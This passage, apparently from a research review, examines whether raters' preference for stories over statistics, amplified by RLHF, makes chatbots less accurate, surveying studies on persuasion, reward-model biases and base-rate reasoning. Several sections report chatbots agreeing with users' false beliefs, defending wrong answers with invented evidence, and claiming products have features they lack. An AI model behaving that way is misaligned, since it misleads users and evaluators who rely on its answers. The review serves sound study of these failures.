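Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus (2024) reached a compatible conclusion in *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials*. Statistics became more persuasive relative to testimonials as the issue became more remote from the reader, and when readers had been thinking about it in abstract terms. Two earlier studies of the same idea had produced weaker results. A reviewer objected that statistics can also be concrete, since 25% means one person in four. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus replied that a figure for a group is still more abstract than one person's fate. The counted story in the screening example falls between a group figure and one person's fate, because it describes a group but gives the reader 98 people with letters to picture.

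Most persuasion experiments do not make people choose between a story and statistics that contradict it, but *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014) did. In its first study, 293 people chose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favoured one policy, and a colleague's experience favoured the other. Making people more involved in the decision reduced their reliance on the anecdote, but they relied on it more when the involvement came from feeling vulnerable.

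An anecdote can also influence people who can see the relevant figures. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* found this for treatments such as vitamin B-12 injections for chronic headaches, even though the anecdote added no information to the summary figures. But *When and why do people act on flawed science* found no significant effect from adding an anecdote to evidence about exercise or tidier classrooms, although persuasiveness ratings averaged 3.29 with the anecdote and 2.93 without it. That experiment had only about 90 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

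### Easier to follow and harder to forget

Stories have a clearer advantage in comprehension and memory. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, a meta-analysis covering more than 33,000 people, found that readers understood and remembered stories better than explanatory texts by more than half a standard deviation. The explanatory texts were not necessarily statistical. *Stories, statistics, and memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2023) compared stories with statistics directly and found that people later recalled stories more easily, and that statistics lost their influence on people's beliefs faster than stories did.

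Memory probably has little effect on a label if the rater chooses while both answers are still on the screen. It matters more for the person who asked the question. A patient who reads both the strain story and "about 9%", for example, may remember only the story a week later. But better comprehension could affect the label immediately, and could favour the correct answer if that answer is also a story.

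### True observations and a false cause

When a story and a statistic support the same conclusion, researchers can't tell whether the story could have led people to a wrong conclusion. *Causal Narratives* (Charles and Kendall, 2025) addressed this by giving people a small dataset and a misleading story about it.

Each of the dataset's 16 rows showed a choice (blue or green), a symbol (a triangle or a #) and an outcome (on or off). The outcome was on in half of the blue rows and half of the green rows, so the choice made no difference. The triangle appeared only in rows that were both blue and on. Participants decided how often to choose blue. They earned a dollar if the outcome was on, and paid a cost that grew as they moved away from 50%. The best decision was therefore to choose blue half the time.

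One story told participants that the triangle appears only with blue, that the outcome is always on when the triangle appears, and that they should therefore choose blue more often. Both observations are true. The mistake is to infer that blue produces the triangle, which then turns the outcome on. Someone who believed this would calculate:

P(on | blue) = P(triangle | blue) × P(on | triangle) + P(# | blue) × P(on | #)

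= 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The 1/3 is wrong because it comes from all the rows with a #, including the green ones. None of the blue rows with a # are on, so the last term should be zero and the correct probability is 1/2. Anyone could check this by counting the blue rows.

A different story used the same rows to recommend green. In an online sample of 1,527 people, the average share of blue was 18 percentage points higher after the story that recommended blue. Results were similar in a laboratory sample of 103 university students, most of them graduate students. Charles and Kendall also showed some people a story together with a correct summary of the outcomes and advice to stay at 50%. On average, the summary undid only part of the story's effect, although this was less clear among the most attentive participants. Most people gave some credence to both accounts.

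The story could influence choices even when the data contradicted it. In another dataset, choosing blue lowered the chance of a good outcome from 2/3 to 1/3, but many participants who read the story in favor of blue chose it more than half the time.

It is less clear that the story's form was responsible, because the bare advice "Choose BLUE more often than GREEN" moved people almost as far as the full story. Charles and Kendall argue that this happened because many participants had already thought of the false causal chain themselves. Before reading any advice, people chose blue 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% when the data contained no correlations to misread. A rater may therefore accept a wrong story because it matches one she has already made up.

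Charles and Kendall then asked 201 people to write advice for later participants. The writers bid to have their advice shown, and the winners earned money whenever a reader rated their advice helpful. For the dataset in which the choice made no difference, 37% gave correct advice, while 14.5% came up with the false causal chain without having seen it. Another 401 people read the winning advice and rated both the false chain and the correct advice more helpful than a bare recommendation. When the data strongly contradicted the false chain, they rated it less helpful than correct advice.

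These helpfulness ratings are the closest thing to preference labels in the persuasion research. They suggest that readers can penalise a false causal story when the evidence against it is strong and visible, but may reward it when that evidence is less obvious. But readers rated only a few winning pieces of advice, and they did not choose between a story and a correct statistical answer.

### Stories about an AI's predictions

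Researchers have also tested explanations written by language models. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used a method called SHAP to calculate how much each fact about a case pushed a model's prediction up or down. They then had GPT-4 turn these values into a short story about why the model had predicted, for example, that a student would fail mathematics. Members of the public found the stories convincing in 93% of cases, and data scientists in 78%.

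These high figures show that people found the stories acceptable, but they were answering yes or no and had no rival answer to compare. One of the published examples begins by saying that the student "has been going through a challenging time", much as the strain story does. Five of the data scientists objected that such stories make assumptions that may be wrong, and one called this "postulating beyond the facts". Another published example says that a loan applicant lives in their own house, although the accompanying data list the home as rented.

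The stories did help people understand the model. In a survey of 68 people, 84% picked the right summary of why the model had reached its decision when given a story, compared with 34% when given a chart of the SHAP values. On a question about how changes to the applicant's details would affect the decision, the figures were 65% and 49%. However, people agreed with the model's credit decision 44% of the time with either format, which suggests that a story can make an AI's reasons clearer without making people more likely to accept its conclusion.

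Marusich and Dhooghe tested whether explanations help people judge if a model's prediction is right, which is different from understanding why the model made it. They asked 320 people to judge 20 cases each, deciding either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o. A quarter of them got no explanation, while the others read one in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose.

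Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The increase was less certain for persuasive explanations, and it tapered off for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because exaggerated language put people off. An unplanned analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

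This extra reliance may be harmful even if accuracy doesn't change. When there are two options, people are right if they follow a right prediction or reject a wrong one. Suppose that the AI is right 70% of the time, and that people follow 80% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones (the last two figures are invented). They will be right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68% of the time. If explanations add five percentage points to both rates, accuracy rises to 70%, although people have become no better at spotting errors. If the AI were right only 30% of the time, the same change would lower accuracy from 52% to 50%.

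The study also defines a narrative broadly, as any connected prose that explains a prediction, not only a causal story. It compared narratives with no explanation at all. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of adding an explanation than about choosing a story over a statistical explanation.

### Confidence without discrimination

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether people can spot errors. Its 301 participants read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. These models are now old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models varied in confidence.

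The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, scored 75% to 78%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers could not get from the text.

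In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The longest typically had 64 to 115 words, while the shortest answers had about nine and said only how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was correct but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest answers, and the data favoured no real difference between the two.

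People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When the researchers selected the responses in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. So an explanation can help people spot errors if it indicates where errors are likely, which extra length alone did not do.

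### Liking, believing and knowing

A rater can prefer an answer because she likes it, believes it or knows that it is correct, and the preference label is the same in each case. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* found that people who tell stories seem warmer, while people who use numbers seem more competent. One rater might therefore choose the strain story because it is kind, even though she knows that the patient's chance of being ill is 9%, while another might choose it because she believes it. Asking for accuracy could change the first rater's choice, but the second already thinks that she is rewarding accuracy.

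Belief only helps training if raters believe correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues' 59% would give the correct answer a lead of about 0.36 Bradley–Terry points. This is only a rough guide to how raters would do, because the researchers compared answers to different questions. A rater sees two answers to the same question and may notice an error because the answers disagree.

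Suppose a fluent explanation adds another 0.5 points (an invented figure), whether or not the answer is correct. The table shows how often raters would then choose the correct answer.

| Which answer has the fluent explanation | Raters who choose the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Both or neither | 59% |
| Only the correct one | 70% |
| Only the wrong one | 47% |

If both answers have a fluent explanation, its effect cancels out. If fluent explanations accompany correct and wrong answers equally often, the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancel, and raters still choose the correct answer about 58% to 59% of the time. A developer who checked only how often the labels were right would barely notice the bias. The reward model could still learn to favor fluent explanations, and training a chatbot with it could make the chatbot more convincing without making it more accurate.

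## How does a small bias in the labels change a trained model?

Suppose raters choose a story over an equally correct statistical answer 60% of the time. A chatbot trained on their choices could in theory end up telling stories almost always, rather than about 60% of the time, because fine-tuning keeps shifting it towards whichever answer scores higher, even when the difference in score is small.

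### From 60% to 98%

If raters choose one answer 60% of the time, its Bradley–Terry lead is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes what would happen if fine-tuning did nothing except raise the average score: *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the best strategy as producing the top-scoring answer every time. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the starting model, so the chatbot maximises:

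average score − L × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and L sets the strength of the penalty. Call an answer's probability q before fine-tuning and p afterwards. Moving a little probability from the statistical answer to the story gains the story's lead in score. It also adds to the penalty, by L times the difference between ln(p/q) for the story and ln(p/q) for the statistical answer. At the optimum the gain and the cost are equal, which gives:

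odds of the story after training = odds before training × exp(lead / L)

By the same reasoning, for any number of answers, each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/L). With a lead of ln 1.5 and L = 0.1, the odds of the story rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58.

| Penalty strength L | Factor by which the odds rise | Stories after training, if 50% before | Stories after training, if 10% before |
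|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

The chatbot matches the raters' 60% only in the first row, and only if it started with an even split. The starting point matters because fine-tuning multiplies the probabilities the model already gives to each answer, so no score can make a model tell stories if it starts with no chance of telling them. Experiments with two small models in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) showed that an answer that starts with nearly all the probability can keep it, whatever the raters prefer.

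Direct preference optimization uses the same relationship without a separate reward model. It takes L × ln(p/q) as the answer's score, so in the ideal case it produces the same chatbot.

### When more stories mean more errors

A chatbot that tells more stories is not necessarily wrong more often, since the counted story in the screening example is correct. The effect on accuracy depends on how much raters reward correctness and which stories the starting model tends to write.

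Suppose the starting model answers the tired patient with the strain story 40% of the time, the bare figure 40%, "about 90%" 15% and the counted story 5%, so it is right 45% of the time. Suppose also that L = 0.1 and that the points for form and correctness are added together. The table shows how often the trained model would be right. All figures are invented for illustration.

| How often raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one in the same form | Right after training, if raters don't care about form | Right after training, if they choose stories 60% of the time |
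|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 12% |
| 55% | 86% | 51% |
| 60% | 98% | 89% |

In the second row, raters are indifferent to correctness, but their preference for stories cuts the chatbot's accuracy from 45% to 12% because most of the starting model's stories are wrong. If its stories were right as often as its plain answers, this preference would not affect accuracy. In the last row, the amplification mostly favours correct answers, and the chatbot usually tells the counted story.

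So the outcome depends heavily on whether raters can recognise the correct answer even slightly more often than chance. The readers of AI explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study scored about 59% on general knowledge questions, which would put them near the last row. But raters who believe that a positive test means illness would choose the wrong answer more often than the right one, as in the first row.

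### Why real training may differ

The calculation assumes that the reward model learns raters' preferences exactly and that fine-tuning reaches the best possible result. In practice, developers have limited labels, the reward model makes mistakes, and fine-tuning stops after a limited number of steps. The chatbot's answers may therefore shift much less than the table suggests. Training on problems with checkable answers may also move the chatbot back towards correct answers.

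Whether a value of L such as 0.1 is strong or weak depends on the scale of the developer's scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving L.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that raters share. If raters prefer stories 60% of the time, a sample of 100 labels might show a preference anywhere from 50% to 70%. A million labels would show almost exactly 60%, and the reward model would learn the bias more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about raters who work under stress. Random differences between raters tend to cancel out, but a shift that affects most of them in the same direction does not. They propose ways to look for such a shift but report no measurements of one.

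The reward model can also exaggerate a bias before fine-tuning begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of answers that researchers had altered to differ in one feature, such as length or jargon. Reward models scored the vague or jargon-filled answer higher far more often than people chose it. The gap between reward models and people was much smaller for structured formatting. If reward models exaggerated a bias toward stories in the same way, the lead could be larger than 0.41 points.

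Raters' preferences can also vary widely between stories, even when the average preference is small. Suppose raters choose nine out of ten stories 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which contains an obvious blunder, only 1% of the time. The nine each lead by 0.41 points and the tenth trails by 4.6, so the average story is slightly behind. Very light training would make stories a little rarer. Stronger training would almost eliminate the stories with blunders that raters notice and make the others dominant.

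### A test on agreement with the user

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used this formula to study a different bias, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They proved that training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers from the starting model tend to have higher values of exp(r/L). They also checked how often public reward models give agreeing answers higher scores.

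The questions came from factual tests, with an added remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

The researchers next generated several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, which is a simple way to select for what the reward model favors without retraining anything. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority.

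Agreeing with a user is different from telling a causal story, but an answer could do both. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer an answer that repeats it. They conjecture, but did not test, that this bias is strongest when users rate answers to their own questions. An example would be a patient who already thinks she is ill and rates the replies to her own message.

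They also derive the smallest correction to the scores that would stop training from increasing agreement, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every answer that agrees with a user who is wrong. But a similar penalty on stories would lower the score of the counted story as much as that of the strain story.

### Losing the word "probably"

The best-documented case of label bias carrying through to a chatbot involves expressions of uncertainty, which matter here because correct statistical answers are full of them. "You are probably healthy" and "about 9%" both leave room for the opposite outcome, while the strain story can present an illness as certain.

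Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tracked expressions of certainty and uncertainty through each stage of training, using models from 2023 and earlier. In four preference datasets, hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, a small difference worth very roughly 0.1 Bradley–Terry points. Raters preferred answers with no comment on certainty at all, as expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers.

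The researchers then scored replies to questions about capital cities with a public reward model trained on these datasets. Plain replies averaged 4.03, replies that began with a phrase such as "I'm certain" averaged 0.82, and hedged replies averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged replies corresponds to raters choosing the plain reply more than 99% of the time. The labels don't suggest so strong a preference. The comparison isn't exact, because the labels covered all kinds of text and a reply that hedges about a country's capital may deserve a lower score. Still, the reward model's bias looks much larger than the raters'.

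The chatbots changed in the same direction. When the researchers asked models to indicate how sure they were, those that had not been through RLHF used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF versions used more expressions of certainty. Across the nine chatbots tested, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

These results come from different models and datasets, so they don't trace one bias through a single training run. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the reward model's part more cleanly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and from 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently rated the confident copy higher, whether raters had chosen or rejected the original answer. Preference datasets rarely contain such confidence scores, so the reward models had probably learned to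 reward confidence more generally and applied this to a format that few raters had judged.

Leng and colleagues also tried two repairs. The first retrains the reward model so that high confidence raises the score of a chosen answer and lowers the score of a rejected one. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during fine-tuning:

adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

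Here r is the answer's score without its confidence statement, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to an answer that scores one point above the recent average and subtracts 0.8 points from an answer that scores one point below it.

Ordinary RLHF had made the chatbots' stated confidence less accurate. Both repairs made it more accurate on six sets of questions, while the number of correct answers stayed about the same or rose. On school mathematics problems, the first repair reduced one model's average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and the model's accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

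Neither repair would help when raters like a wrong story, because the first relies on the chosen answer being the good one and the second relies on a high score indicating quality. If raters chose the strain story over "about 9%", both repairs would train the chatbot to tell the strain story more confidently.

The evidence that RLHF harms calibration is mixed. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), cites a 2023 study in which models' numerical statements of confidence became better calibrated after RLHF, while the probabilities they assigned to their own words became worse calibrated. The effect may therefore depend on the model and on how researchers measure its confidence. Some newer evidence suggests a bias in the labels themselves, since HUMAINE's raters slightly preferred answers with worse calibration.

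### A phrase that spread

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that current models still pick up small biases from preference labels. The phrase "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language technology research papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in those from 2026. Papers that OpenAI's GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts used it even more often.

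Zamaraeva and colleagues found that raters in open preference datasets, some of them people and others language models, favour answers containing the phrase, and that open reward models do too. They conjecture that training on these preferences made the phrase more common, but they did not test this by training a model with and without them.

They also point to a limitation of comparing answers in pairs. Raters judge each answer in isolation, so a phrase can win votes even if readers tire of it when it appears on every page. Two of the researchers judged examples without knowing where they came from, and found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of the 2019 uses. Preference labels would similarly not measure the downside of a chatbot that turns every question into a story.

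### More convincing, no more correct

The studies described so far concern style. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF also makes wrong answers harder to recognise. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write computer programs. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed their two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code.

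People then judged the answers to 250 questions of each type, with three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
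| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. After RLHF, the reading model defended wrong answers more consistently and with subtler causal fallacies, which made its mistakes harder to spot than before. It also invented more convincing evidence. An evaluator accepted one answer partly because of the economic statistics in a fabricated passage, so false statistics can evidently persuade people, as false stories can.

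A later re-examination casts doubt on this apparently strong support for the worry about preference labels. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages at all. As a result, the reward models could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and the chatbot could not learn to answer correctly.

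Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both the chatbot and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, the opposite of the original result. When they shortened the passages again, the new model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its score rose. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges, so nobody knows whether the remaining errors had become more convincing. They did not rerun the other reading experiment, and they ran only small checks on the programming one, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

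The two results are compatible. Training made the chatbot more accurate when the reward model had the information needed to identify a correct answer, but without that information the reward model could reward only plausibility. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained directly on correctness improved and misled people far less. Their original set-up is a poor imitation of normal training, as Chandna and colleagues argue, but it may be a fair imitation of a rater who sees the patient's three figures and doesn't know how to combine them. That rater is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the passage.

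### Claiming what the buyer wants to hear

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what a chatbot says when it doesn't know the truth. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", which is speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. In the tests, a chatbot advised a shopper who wanted a particular feature, such as a high screen resolution. Only the chatbot could see a table of product details. The researchers varied what the table listed for the cheapest product and counted how often the chatbot claimed it had the feature.

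| What the chatbot's table listed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training did not seem to make the chatbot much more confused about the products. Its beliefs, which the researchers estimated from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question, changed less than its claims did. Similarly, a chatbot might be able to calculate the patient's 9% and still tell her the strain story, so testing whether it can do the calculation would not reveal the problem.

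Paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, also became more common and did more harm to shoppers' choices. It is the behavior in these experiments most like the strain story, whose details are all true. The increases were much smaller on two test sets outside shopping, so the behavior spread only partly beyond the setting where the chatbot learned it.

These figures are weak evidence about human taste because no human supplied the preferences. The trained models came from an earlier paper by the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model played the shopper and chose between two conversations. It chose before learning whether the product had the feature. As training went on, the simulated shopper's satisfaction rose while the real value of its purchases fell.

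The team then showed the simulated shopper the outcome of the purchase before it chose. With these labels, the same kind of training raised both satisfaction and real value. The chatbot trained this way also did better in an online study with human participants. For the screening question, the equivalent would be to collect patients' ratings after a follow-up examination. Of the 98 who tested positive, 89 would then know that the strain story had been wrong in their case.

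Lambert describes a well-known case in which an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the widely used chatbot extremely sycophantic. When a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback has misled people in deployed products, but attribute this to feedback from users and distinguish it from training on hired raters' labels.

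### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model on preference labels and measured whether it then relied less on base rates and more on stories. The experiments above changed how models expressed confidence, agreed with users, argued about passages or described products. Any of these could change without affecting how a model handles base rates.

The experiment would not be very hard to run. Researchers could write the four kinds of answer from the screening example for several thousand questions about single cases, and have raters choose between them. They could then train one copy of a small model on the raters' choices and another on a statistician's, and ask both new questions. Counting stories and correct answers separately would show whether the raters' labels had changed the form of the answers, their accuracy or both. A multiple-choice test like the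 one in *Machine Bullshit* would help show whether a model that gave wrong stories could still pick the right figure.

A university group could run a project of this size. Liang and colleagues trained on 10,000 labels for each task, and each of Chandna and colleagues' longer runs took about three days on eight graphics processors. Testing finished chatbots on probability problems would take even fewer resources, but it can't replace the experiment, because commercial models go through many other kinds of training, any of which could cause their errors.

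## Do current models reason from base rates?

Current AI models can usually work out the tired patient's 9% if she gives them all three figures. They are less consistent when a question contains no figures and they have to estimate the chances themselves. Their errors on such questions might show whether training on preference labels taught them to prefer stories. Several 2026 studies have measured these errors, and some compare models before and after post-training.

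### When the question contains the figures

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 24 new scenarios with the same structure as the screening example. In half of the problems, the test detects 90% of true cases and gives a false positive for 10% of the others. The base rate is 1%, 10% or 30%, so the correct answers are 8%, 50% and 79%. As in the experiment with engineers and lawyers, the final odds should change by the same factor as the starting odds. That factor is 42 when the base rate rises from 1% to 30%.

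In Jhang's preliminary tests, models did so well on structured problems of this kind that they had little room to improve. In later experiments, the form of the request still affected their accuracy. A short step-by-step calculation brought the average error close to its minimum, while asking models to weight several candidate answers raised it by 2.75 percentage points.

Models became better at such problems while developers were already using RLHF. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 ten questions about beliefs, including one on base-rate neglect. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two questions, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each gave mostly rational answers to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five.

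Spelling out each part of a calculation can also make a model's answers more consistent. In Vitali and Banaji's surgery problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered that nurses never operate, which implies a 100% chance that the person is the doctor. It put the chance at 100% in all 210 sessions when it had to give that answer first, but its median estimate was 95% when it estimated the probability first.

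### Famous problems and new ones

A model can do well on a famous problem and badly on an unfamiliar version of it. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of a classic Linda-type conjunction problem but wrongly in all 500 runs of an adapted version, where its average confidence was about 95%.

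The researchers then wrote 30 more conjunction scenarios. Jev was wrong 54% of the time overall. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. Its accuracy was 52% when the single statement came first and 40% when the conjunction came first. In two scenarios, reversing the order changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Jev's makers designed it for fast judgements, so a chatbot that reasons at length may do better. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that language models did much better on standard probability exercises than on counterintuitive ones, where explicit reasoning generally helped.

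Memorization may explain some of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one puzzle, chameleons come in three colours, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. With 13, 15 and 17 chameleons of each colour, they can never all become the same colour. Changing the 13 to 15 makes this possible, because the two equal groups can pair off. Models did well on the original puzzles but often failed the easy versions. They did better when the same easy logic appeared in a new setting, such as football fans switching teams.

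A chatbot that correctly answers the textbook screening problem could therefore be recalling the solution. Jhang's new scenarios reduce this risk, although they still follow the textbook pattern.

Under the conjunction rule, two things can't be more likely together than either is alone. Jhang cites a 2026 experiment in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements broke this rule, compared with 58.5% of people's. One of Jhang's own items describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher. When asked how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club, gpt-6.1-sol said 2%. That answer obeys the rule as long as the model gives him at least a 2% chance of being a long-haul truck driver.

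### Estimates without figures

Most questions about single cases don't come with statistics. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models on 60 short scenarios of this kind, such as whether a student will pass an exam or a shop's online sales will become profitable. They asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%, so any difference shows an inconsistency:

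skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

For example, GPT-5.4 gave one student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, a skew of −8. This method doesn't require a correct answer, so it works for invented students, who have no true chance of passing. But it measures only consistency, so a model that gives 90% and 10% has no skew even if half of such students fail.

Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average skew, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism. It was +10.0 for GPT-5.4, +13.1 for Llama 3.3 70B and +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative skews. The name "optimism" can be misleading. GPT-5.4-mini had a skew of +13.1 because it put the average chance of success at 57% and of failure at 56%. Perhaps naming either outcome prompted the model to generate reasons it might happen, but Cho and Koshiyama did not test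 this.

Another 15 questions stated the probability or made it easy to calculate, such as an applicant's chance of admission when 25% of applicants get in. The models reproduced the stated base rates exactly, but this is an easy test that most people pass too. Kahneman and Tversky's participants gave the base rate when they knew nothing else about a man, and stopped using it once they had read a description of him. The published examples from OptimismBench contain no description that could distract a model from the base rate.

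Five of the models took two more tests. One was for conjunction errors. The other presented evidence in four steps of increasing strength to test whether the model's estimate moved steadily in the right direction. The table shows the results in English.

| Model | Conjunction errors | Steps on which the estimate moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33% |
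| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 28% |

The conjunction test had only ten sets of questions, so one or two errors visibly change the result. The failures to follow the evidence are more worrying, since a model answering at random would move its estimate the wrong way about half the time. Three of the models were also tested in nine other languages, where the failure rate ranged from 26% to 47%, with the highest for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese. These rates don't show how far the estimates moved in the wrong direction, and a drop of one point matters less than a drop of twenty.

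### When a sentence counts as evidence

Cho and Koshiyama also gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet the scenarios with one sentence added. A favourable sentence raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

The researchers call this "narrative susceptibility", but the added sentences often contain real evidence. In one startup scenario, the favourable sentence is that the company has kept several customers through multiple contract cycles, and the unfavourable one is that its expenses are rising almost as fast as its revenue. A sensible investor would also change her estimate after reading either.

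Converting the gaps to odds shows how strong the evidence would have to be to justify them. Around a 50% chance of success, a gap of 20.5 points means the odds are 2.3 times as high with the good sentence as with the bad one, and a gap of 25.8 points means they are 2.9 times as high. Shifts that large were justified if startups with loyal customers have two or three times the odds of success of startups with runaway costs, but too large if the difference is smaller. Nobody has the data to tell which is true, because the startup is invented.

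Some of the other sentences are weaker evidence, such as one that says only that a student now has a clearer sense of the exam's format. A model that weighed evidence well would change its estimate less after this sentence than after one about loyal customers. An average over all the scenarios can't show whether the models did this, but their irregular responses to the four-step evidence suggest they might not have.

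A better test of narrative would add a sentence that makes a good story but has no diagnostic value, like the patient's hard year at work in the screening example. The added sentence should not change the estimate, so any change would be an error. The researchers could also present the same evidence once as an event in a story and once as a frequency, and compare how much the estimate changes.

### Before and after post-training

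Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before post-training with the developers' chat versions of the same models to find out where the skew comes from. The table shows how post-training changed the skew.

| Model family | Pairs compared | Change in skew, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

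After post-training, every Qwen model became less optimistic and every Llama model became more optimistic. The comparisons have some weaknesses, since before post-training the Mistral model gave a readable answer only 11% of the time and the two largest Llama models about 60% of the time. But the changes are too large and too consistent within each family to be just noise.

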